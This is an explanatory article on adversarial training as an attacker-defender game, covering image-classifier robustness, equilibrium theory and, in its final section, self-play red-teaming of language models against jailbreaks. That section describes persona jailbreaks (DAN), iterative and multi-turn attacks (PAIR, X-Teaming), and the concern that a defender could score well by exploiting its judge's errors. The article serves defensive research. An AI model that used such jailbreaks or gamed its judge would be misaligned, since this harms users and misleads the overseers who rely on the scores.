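# Adversarial training as a min-max game between attacker and defender

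## The min-max objective and how it is trained

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models robust to deliberate attack. During training, an attack algorithm searches for small changes to each input that make the current model fail, and the model then learns from the changed inputs. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a model gets it wrong.

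*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formulation, which has two players. An attacker picks the change to each input, within fixed limits, and a defender picks the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, both players are optimization procedures run by the same researchers.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A best response is a player's best move against a given move by the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, it is a saddle point of the payoff, which is a minimum along one player's choices and a maximum along the other's. A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as one set of parameters, while a mixed strategy is a random draw among choices, such as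 a model drawn anew for each query.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's problem as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, (x, y) is an input and its correct label, and E is the average over the distribution of such pairs. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from the perturbation set S, which often contains every change of at most ε per pixel. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The inner maximization is the attacker's search for the δ that makes the loss largest, and the outer minimization is the defender's search for the θ that makes the average loss under this attack smallest.

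The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second, knowing θ, and picks a separate δ for every input. This order is pessimistic for the defender, because an attacker who had to commit before seeing the model could do no better. Planning against a worst case is much older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace it through robust optimization to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published work in 1945 on decision functions that minimize the maximum risk.

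### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1) and receives an input x = (0.3, 0.1) with label y = +1. Its prediction is the sign of the score w·x = 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, and the prediction is correct when the margin is positive.

To lower the score, an attacker who can move each coordinate by at most ε subtracts ε from the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and adds ε to the second, which has a negative weight. The worst change is therefore −ε·sign(w). At ε = 0.1 the input becomes (0.2, 0.2) and the margin drops to 0.2. At ε = 0.2 it becomes (0.1, 0.3), the margin is −0.1, and the label flips. The drop is always ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3ε, so the label flips at ε = 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

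This sum also helps explain why images are so vulnerable. A 32 × 32 image with three colour values per pixel contains 3,072 numbers. Changing each by at most ε can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of 3,072 absolute weights, even when the individual changes are too small to see.

The defender's update also comes from this formula. The worst-case margin, w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), rises fastest when w moves in the direction x − ε·sign(w), which is the attacked input, (0.1, 0.3) at ε = 0.2. Adding twice this vector to w gives weights of (2.2, −0.4). The ordinary margin is now 0.62 and the worst-case margin is 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.10, so the classifier withstands the attack, mainly because it relies less on the second coordinate.

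### Searching for the attack, then updating the model

No such formula exists for a deep network. As a function of δ, the loss has many separate peaks, so the attacker has to search for a δ that makes the loss large.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss, and moves every pixel by the full ε that way:

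x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM finds the exact worst case for the linear classifier above, but on a network, how close it gets to the worst case depends on how nearly linear the loss is over the whole distance ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the result to the perturbation set. With a limit per pixel, the projection just clips each pixel back to within ε of its original value. One round of adversarial training then runs as follows:

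1. Take a batch of training inputs.
2. For each input, pick a random starting point inside the perturbation set and run PGD from there against the current parameters.
3. Holding the attacked inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to θ and take an ordinary training step that lowers it.
4. Go on to the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On MNIST they ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, for pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 they ran 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, for pixel values from 0 to 255. They used one random start per image because each image gets a new start whenever training returns to it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* treats this loop as two players who respond to each other in turn, though in practice the defender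 takes one small step per turn rather than making a full best response.

Training with the extra attack steps makes a network much more robust to PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images and 90.3% of clean ones, but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network had learned to recognize them. The same network trained on PGD examples scored 56.1% against FGSM and 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps.

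### What Danskin's theorem allows

The update in step 3 assumes that δ can be held fixed, even though the worst δ depends on θ and changes when θ is updated. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, gives conditions under which this assumption is valid.

Let φ(θ) be the largest loss that any δ in S can cause on one input. Suppose that S is compact (for a per-pixel limit, closed and bounded), and that the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously with θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction, equal to the largest slope of the loss in that direction among the worst-case δs. If a single δ is the worst, φ is differentiable and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that δ. This is why the best direction for the linear classifier was the attacked input itself.

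Neural networks meet these conditions only loosely. Common components such as ReLU units and max-pooling make the gradient of the loss jump at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argued that these points are too rare for training to hit. PGD also stops at local maxima. They replied that a local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller set of changes, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. This is much weaker than progress against S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models (2019)* concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is not solved exactly, and relies on the method's record in practice.

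Ties between worst-case changes cause a subtler problem. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that stepping against the loss gradient at any worst-case δ lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is wrong, and that such a step can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two changes tie for the worst and have loss gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step against (1, 2) lowers the loss of the first change at a rate of 5 but raises the loss of the second at a rate of 3, so the maximum goes up. A step along (−1, 0) would have lowered both. Mądry and colleagues had proved that moving *along* the gradient raises the maximum and inferred that moving against it must lower the maximum, but at a tie both directions can raise it.

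*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness (2024)* describes the remedy that Latorre's group proposed, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples for the same input. But Latorre and colleagues report that plain PGD training performs better on networks with both ReLU units and batch normalization, a common way of rescaling signals between layers. They add that current theory cannot explain this, so the usual update is supported more by experience than by proof.

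### The evidence in 2017

The early case for PGD was also experimental. Mądry and colleagues took five test images, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. Five images are limited evidence for this conjecture, and the paper acknowledges that isolated, much higher peaks could exist where gradient searches do not find them.

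Network size also mattered, because a robust classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each input on the right side of its decision boundary. This takes a more intricate boundary than separating the inputs alone. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from clean images. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times as wide raised clean accuracy under PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

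The best MNIST network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the tests, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts at ε = 0.3. The best CIFAR-10 network, a wide one, reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the strongest attack at ε = 8/255. Without adversarial training, the same wide network scored 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under attack.

### Robust accuracy now, and its price

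Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Most researchers now measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The 2017 model scores 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists CIFAR-10 results at the same ε = 8/255.

The highest figure from 2025 or 2026 that no later attack is known to have reduced appears to be 74.97%, reported by Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). They trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs, mostly on images from a diffusion model. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, their reported speed implies about 43 hours of training on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI hardware. The RobustBench leaderboard does not list this model. The top entry there, at 73.71%,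 is a network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Lipschitz Thinking (2026)*, a review from October 2026, still gives that result, rounded to 74%, as the state of the art.

Two defences had slightly higher AutoAttack scores, but their scores fell under attacks better suited to them. One is MeanSparse, a modification of Bartoldson's network. The other is from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, by Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), who add random noise and a smoothing filter in front of an adversarially trained network. They suspect that part of their gain at larger perturbations comes from gradient masking, in which the filter makes gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model more robust.

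| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | none listed | not listed |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed | over 10²¹ operations, 300 million synthetic images |
| MeanSparse, on RobustBench | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | builds on the model above |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | none known | 10,000 epochs on a TPU v4-256 |
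| Stalder and colleagues | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% | about 35% of the operations of the 73.71% model |

The inner maximization accounts for much of the computation in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. They also fitted scaling laws, which relate robustness to model size, data and computation, and these predict that robustness will plateau near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their own model used. Model errors may not account for all of the remaining 10%. In a small study with human viewers, the team estimated that about 10% of the images attacked within a limit of 8/255 per pixel no longer fit their original labels, so people get them "wrong" too.

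Robust models also lose accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at this ε with standard ones. On average, the robust models trailed the best standard model, which reached 99.5%, by 12.0 percentage points, and trailed standard networks of the same or a similar architecture by 7.6. The ten most robust trailed the best standard model by 5.9 points, and Wu's transformer trails it by 3.7. The gap is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, robust models trailed standard networks of a matching architecture by an average of 17.5 points.

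### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

Suppose the cross-entropy on some input stays below ln 2, about 0.69, for every δ in S. Then the correct label always keeps more than half of the probability, and no attack in S can succeed on that input. A statement about averages follows. Any input on which some attack succeeds has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so the share of such inputs cannot exceed the value of the objective divided by 0.69. A true value of 0.07 would leave at most about 10% of inputs open to attack by any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. (The reverse does not hold, since a loss above 0.69 can go with a right answer, and Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, build on this mismatch between loss and error.)

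PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it finds one δ and the loss there, while the maximum over S may be higher. Accuracy under attack is likewise only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The gap can be large. The measured robust accuracy of one 2021 model on RobustBench fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% once evaluators added attacks computed on a related network.

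A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a verifier, a program that proves for a given input that no change in S alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds, and accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation (2026)* points out. The two bounds are close for one small network on RobustBench that was trained with verification in mind. Its certified accuracy is 32.24%, its AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64%, and its clean accuracy is 44.73%.

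The guarantee applies to one fixed θ and depends on the global maximum over δ at that θ. It does not require the two players to reach an equilibrium. A defender with a proven low worst-case loss is safe from every attack in S, even if other parameters would do better or further training would change θ.

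## Whether the game has an equilibrium and whether training finds it

The worst-case guarantee does not depend on an equilibrium. Equilibria do matter for whether a defender can do better by drawing a model at random than by fixing one, and for whether training that alternates between the players has a point to converge to.

### Min-max solutions and saddle points

A min-max solution is the set of parameters that gives the defender the lowest loss when the defender commits first and the attacker then replies. The defender might still want to switch to another model after seeing the attack. At a saddle point, neither player can gain by switching alone.

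If the attacker commits first, the outcome is the max-min value, which is never higher than the min-max value. A saddle point can exist only if the two values are equal.

Suppose the defender has two classifiers, h₁ and h₂, which both classify some input correctly. Changing the input by δ₁ fools only h₁, and changing it by δ₂ fools only h₂. The defender loses 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

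| | Attacker plays δ₁ | Attacker plays δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays h₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Defender plays h₂ | 0 | 1 |

Either classifier is a min-max solution, with a worst-case loss of 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the classifier that withstands the change and has a loss of 0. The gap between 1 and 0 rules out a pure equilibrium, and players who take turns cycle forever. The attacker answers h₁ with δ₁, the defender switches to h₂, the attacker switches to δ₂, and the defender returns to h₁.

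Now let the defender use h₁ with probability p. The change δ₁ then succeeds with probability p, and δ₂ with probability 1 − p. The defender minimizes the larger of these probabilities by choosing p = 1/2, which makes the expected loss 1/2 whatever the attacker does. At equilibrium the attacker must also randomize evenly, because a defender who knew the attacker would use δ₁ would play h₂ every time.

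The attacker may know the odds, but the draw must stay secret until the attacker has acted. An attacker who sees it first picks the matching change, and the loss returns to 1. Retrying works nearly as well if the defender draws afresh for each query, because an attacker who submits δ₁ five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

### Which versions of the game have an equilibrium

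Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that randomization also closes the gap when the defender chooses among infinitely many parameter settings, as real defenders do. Their defender picks a probability distribution over parameters, and their attacker may move each input to a random point within ε. The loss must be bounded and meet a mild continuity condition, which ensures that the attacker can reach the maximum loss. The error rate of a network with continuous activation functions meets both conditions.

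Under these assumptions, min-max equals max-min. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to approach one, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. For any positive tolerance, some random mix of models has a worst-case loss within that tolerance of the best possible value.

Finding such a mix is a separate problem. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that trains several models together, shifts probability towards those with lower loss, and attacks them with a noisy version of PGD. They proved that an idealized, continuous-time version converges to a mixed equilibrium. Actual training takes discrete steps with a handful of models, so the proof supports the design but doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

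Whether a pure equilibrium exists depends partly on the attacker's penalty for changing inputs. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-class game has no pure equilibrium when the attacker is penalized either for each input moved or for the distance moved. Under either penalty, the attacker moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. When the penalty is per input, these attacks remove the correctly classified inputs from a strip just inside the boundary, so any inputs left there belong to the other class. The defender then does better by relabelling the strip, but this moves the boundary and gives the attacker new inputs to attack.

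Without the charge, the same game can have a pure equilibrium. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves of equal width, centred on −2 and 2, and ε is 0.5. The attacker moves every input 0.5 towards the boundary at 0, including inputs that cannot cross it. The centres move to −1.5 and 1.5, the best boundary is still 0, and neither player gains by changing strategy. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological because it requires the attacker to alter every input, even when doing so achieves nothing. With a self-driving car, the attacker would have to alter every image the camera might receive.

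Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, showed that such equilibria are not limited to normally distributed data. With two classes and no penalty on the attacker, a pure equilibrium always exists if the defender can divide the input space between the labels in any way. In practice, the defender can choose only divisions that its network can represent.

An example from Meunier and colleagues helps show why this freedom matters. Half the inputs are negative examples, all at 0 on a line, and the other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier labels as positive only the points to the left of −1/2, and another only the points to the right of 1/2. Under attack, each gets every input wrong. Picking one of the two at random, with equal probability, lowers the error to 3/4, because the attacker must move each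 negative example either left or right, which fools only one of the classifiers.

The random draw is the best option for a defender limited to these two classifiers, but a classifier that labels everything negative misclassifies only half of the examples. The attacker can ensure that no classifier does better by moving all the positive examples to 0, where they are indistinguishable from the negative ones. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium with a lower loss than the random draw.

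With two classes, some deterministic rule always does at least as well as a given random mix of models. The mix labels each input "positive" with some probability, and each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic rule that labels an input "positive" when that probability exceeds t. Averaged over all t, the error rate of these rules under attack equals that of the mix, so at least one of them does no worse. That rule may lie outside the set of models available to the defender, which is why a random draw can still beat every model in the set. Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. The threshold argument works only for two classes, and Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that randomization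 can play a "crucial role" when there are more.

In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Pal and Vidal found an equilibrium in a game where the classifier is fixed and the attacker and defender each add a change of length at most ε to the input at the same time. The defender has to use the same change, or draw changes from the same distribution, for every input, because a real defence receives the attacked input without knowing the original. Pal and Vidal assume that the decision boundary is flat within 2ε of each input.

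When the boundary is flat, the attacker does best by moving the input straight toward it, whatever the defender does. This is FGSM adapted to Euclidean distance. The defender's best reply is a shift that protects as many inputs as possible, or a random draw among equally good shifts, which Pal and Vidal treat as a form of randomized smoothing. A single best shift does just as well, so this game also has a pure equilibrium. On pairs of MNIST digits, the defence raised average accuracy under the equilibrium attack from 53.3% to 71.2%. Pal and Vidal measured this on linear approximations of the classifiers around each input, so the flatness assumption held by construction.

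### Randomized defences under stronger attacks

Pinot and colleagues also proved that a random mix of classifiers can beat any deterministic classifier when the attacker incurs a penalty for changing an input. The mix combines the original classifier, h₁, with h₂, the defender's best reply to the attack on h₁. The proof relies heavily on the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and the defender uses h₁ 90% of the time. A change that fools only h₂ gains the attacker 0.1, so it is not worth making. A change that fools only h₁ now succeeds 90% of the time instead of always. The defender therefore gains some protection without exposing a new weakness. However, standard robustness tests do not penalize the attacker.

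Pinot and colleagues built such a mix by adversarially training one network and then training a second in the normal way on attacks against the first. The defence used the second network for 20% of queries. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the mix had an accuracy of 0.55 under a 100-step PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.83 for the single network.

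This gain did not hold up against a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the adapted PGD had a basic flaw, which was that it followed the gradient of the two networks' average loss. If one change fools the first network and a very different change fools the second, that gradient can point between them, towards a change that fools neither. Their attack, ARC, takes the networks in turn and keeps a new change only if it does not raise the expected accuracy.

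Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defence with ResNet-20, a small network. A single adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 45.66%. The random pair appeared to reach 61.10% under the adapted PGD but fell to 40.71% under ARC, below the single model. The same reversal occurred on all five architectures they tried. PGD with ten random restarts did not expose the problem, as the pair still scored 62.95%. Under ARC, the best choice of odds was to use the first network every time, without randomizing.

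In a follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a draw between two classifiers helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates under attack. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but has no single change that fools both. An even draw then has an error rate of

½(e₁ + e₂ − s)

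and it beats both classifiers exactly when s is larger than the difference between e₁ and e₂. If s is smaller than that, the better classifier alone is the best choice. In the two-by-two game all three quantities equal 1, which gives the loss of 1/2. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and an s of 0.2, the even draw would have an error rate of 0.35.

In practice s is hard to make large, because a change that fools one network often fools another. The second network in the defence of Pinot and colleagues had no robustness of its own, so e₂ was 1, and s had to exceed the first network's robust accuracy before the draw could help.

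Random mixes can still bring modest gains when every member is robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five ResNet-20 networks in sequence, each on attacks against the current mix. Against the ARC attack, the mix had a robust accuracy of 47.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.99% for a single network. Much of this gain needed no special method, since a mix of five networks adversarially trained separately from different random starting points reached 45.77%. Each query runs only one network, so the mix needs no more computation per answer than a single model, but the defender has to train and store all five.

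### Cycling under alternating best responses

Even where a pure equilibrium exists, players who take turns may never reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a linear classifier with two classes. The features are independent within each class, and each has an average of μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class. A feature is weak if |μ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average link to the label. In each round, the attacker makes the worst change against the current weights, and the defender retrains fully on the result.

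Suppose a weak feature has a mean of 0.01 in the positive class, ε is 0.02, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker subtracts 0.02, which moves the mean to −0.01, so retraining gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then does the most damage by adding 0.02 to the original data, which moves the mean to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. The sign of the weight keeps flipping. The weight of a strong feature with a mean of 0.05 would stay positive, because the attack could only lower the mean to 0.03.

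In the general theorem, a weight could become zero instead of changing sign. Balcan and colleagues therefore added conditions under which the weights provably never converge. Roughly, the data must contain many weak features, and training must penalize large weights strongly enough.

The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium. The attacker subtracts 0.01, half of what the limit allows, which makes the weak feature's mean zero in both classes. The feature then doesn't help the defender distinguish the classes, so the defender gives it zero weight. Changing a feature with zero weight can't raise the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change the perturbation either. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which gives every weak feature zero weight.

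If the players take turns, they do not stay there. When the defender gives the feature zero weight, the usual worst-case formula does not perturb it. The feature's mean then returns to 0.01, which gives the defender a reason to use it again.

The equilibrium depends on an attacker who keeps altering a feature that the defender ignores. It therefore does not contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues, who penalize the attacker for such needless changes. Under that penalty, the attacker would stop altering the feature and the defender would use it again. The equilibrium is also consistent with the other results. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues allows for pure equilibria, since a fixed choice is a random draw with all the probability on one option. In the game of Pal and Vidal, the defender never retrains the classifier.

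Balcan and colleagues tested the cycling on synthetic data with one strong feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also solved the min-max problem directly, by putting the formula for the worst change into the loss and minimizing it. The resulting classifier scored 70% on both measures, as expected from one that relies on the strong feature alone.

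The scores are extreme because there are so many weak features. Each one predicts the class poorly, but the average of 2,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so a mean of 0.01 identifies the class almost perfectly. An attack that moves the mean to −0.01 makes the average indicate the wrong class almost every time.

On real images, the size of the effect depended on how many gradient steps the defender took before the attacker moved again. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST at ε = 64/255. With one step per round, alternating training and direct min-max training performed similarly. Compared with one step, the robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. With five steps, alternating training was at about 20% robust accuracy by the tenth round,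 while direct min-max training had reached about 80%.

Danskin's theorem explains the similarity at one step, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising, because a single step against a fresh worst-case attack is a step on the min-max objective. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack before every update, so it is much closer to the direct method than to the version that cycles. Reusing the same attacked inputs for several updates would bring it closer to the cycling version.

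## Training language models against automated attackers

An attacker on an image classifier may change each pixel by at most ε, but text has no comparable limit, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Researchers therefore give the attacker a seed, such as a plain request for help with a crime, and let it change the wording as long as the intent stays the same.

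The search for an attack also changes, because an attacker can't adjust a word by a small step along a gradient, as it can a pixel. In most recent methods, the attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It writes a prompt, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. The defender learns from its replies in the same way. Both scores come from a judge, usually another language model, which labels the reply as harmful or harmless. The scores are therefore only as reliable as the judge, whereas an attack on an image classifier can be checked against the image's correct label.

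Unlike an image classifier, the defender can refuse a request. A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless, so training includes harmless requests and penalizes the defender for refusing them.

Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its content rules. Ma, Yang and colleagues proposed a forerunner, the Red Teaming Game, in 2023. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures before others do.

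### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses self-play, meaning that the two roles train together, each against the current version of the other. Under the attacker's instructions, the model rewrites a seed prompt to make a harmful request harder to recognize or a harmless one look harmful. Under the defender's instructions, the same model then replies to the rewritten prompt without seeing the original. Half of the seed prompts go to the defender unchanged.

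The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses as many for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the total. If each part is worth one point, the defender's scores are:

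| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful prompts but 0 on harmless ones, where a good answer would score 2. To keep the mix of prompts balanced, the attacker earns a separate reward when its rewritten prompt keeps the seed prompt's harmful or harmless label.

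### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues proved a safety theorem for a simpler zero-sum game. An unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender, a refusal scores 0, and other safe replies score 0 or more. At a Nash equilibrium, the theorem states, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof takes three steps:

1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender cannot gain by switching to this strategy, so its score must already be at least 0.
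2. Suppose that some prompt draws an unsafe reply. An attacker who sent this prompt every time would hold the defender to −1.
3. The attacker would therefore gain by switching, which cannot happen at equilibrium. No such prompt exists.

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually draw their replies at random. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof then shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the defender answers some prompt well 90% of the time, for a score of 0.5, and unsafely 10% of the time, for a score of −1. Its average is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. If another prompt gives the defender an average of 0, the attacker has no reason to send this one, so the defender has no reason to fix its unsafe replies.

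Wen and colleagues closed this gap with a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusal always scores at least 0, so the best reply does too. Any reply the defender uses with positive probability must match the best score, because dropping a worse one would raise the average score. Every reply the defender might give is therefore safe. The proof does not use the attacker's strategy, but it assumes that the defender already answers every prompt as well as possible, which is what training has to achieve.

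The theorem of Liu and colleagues also allows for a useless defender that refuses everything. This defender is safe, and it can be part of an equilibrium if no reply to some prompt scores above 0. The attacker sends that prompt every time, so the defender gains nothing by answering other prompts better. Subgame perfection excludes this outcome whenever a helpful answer to some prompt scores above 0. But both theorems define safety by the score, so a harmful reply that the judge misses counts as safe.

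The game used in training differs from the one in the theorem. With the equal weights in the table, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, so a score of at least 0 guarantees safety only if harm carries more weight than refusal. Training also adds rewards for format and for keeping the seed's intent, which are not zero-sum. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as approximations to fixed limits on the players. Under these limits, attackers must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and defenders must not refuse harmless prompts.

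Liu and colleagues conclude that the theorem applies unchanged within these limits. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same prompt, and the limits exclude both. A modified proof could let the defender refuse only harmful prompts and let the attacker replace only its harmful ones. Liu and colleagues also say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one.

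### Results of self-play

The experiments compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the rate on disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after defender-only training, and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, the two methods had nearly equal rates of 10.4% and 10.6%.

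All four figures for trained models come from training runs that also included ordinary conversations. Without those conversations, self-play cut the rate on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

The defender-only model trained on plain seed prompts, while the self-play model also trained on rewritten ones. The comparison therefore does not show whether the gain came from an attacker that kept adapting or just from exposure to disguised prompts.

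Liu and colleagues also tested the 14B model with attacks that adapt to its replies. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt, succeeded on 21.8% of test cases before self-play and 10.8% after. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 76% of 50 harmful requests before self-play and 66% after, a difference of only five requests.

A defender can score well by exploiting its judge's mistakes, but Liu and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence that this did not explain their results. First, they trained a 7B model with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and scored it with WildGuard, and it beat the model trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. Second, the PAIR and X-Teaming tests also used other judges. Third, the method improved refusal of harmful prompts on four benchmarks with predefined labels, except for a small decline for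 one Llama model on one benchmark.

### Separate models and swapped rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) rejected both the zero-sum payoff and using one model as both attacker and defender. They argued that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues, who also used separate models, argued that opposing goals pull shared parameters in conflicting directions.

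The objection to zero-sum rewards is that the attacker can win by confusing the defender into replying with gibberish, without ever getting a harmful answer. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, so it scores badly for the defender and therefore well for the attacker.

AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues proposed, gives the attacker the opposite goal to the defender's instead of the negative of the defender's score. On a harmful seed, the defender gains by deflecting, which means offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker gains when the defender complies. On a harmless seed, the defender gains by complying and the attacker gains when it deflects. A gibberish response neither complies nor deflects, so it no longer helps the attacker.

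The judge picks the better of two texts, because language models are more reliable at comparing texts than at giving a single text a numerical score. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. A prompt that departs from the seed's intent automatically loses to one that keeps it. Both models generate their texts using a running average of their recent parameters, which changes more smoothly than the latest parameters.

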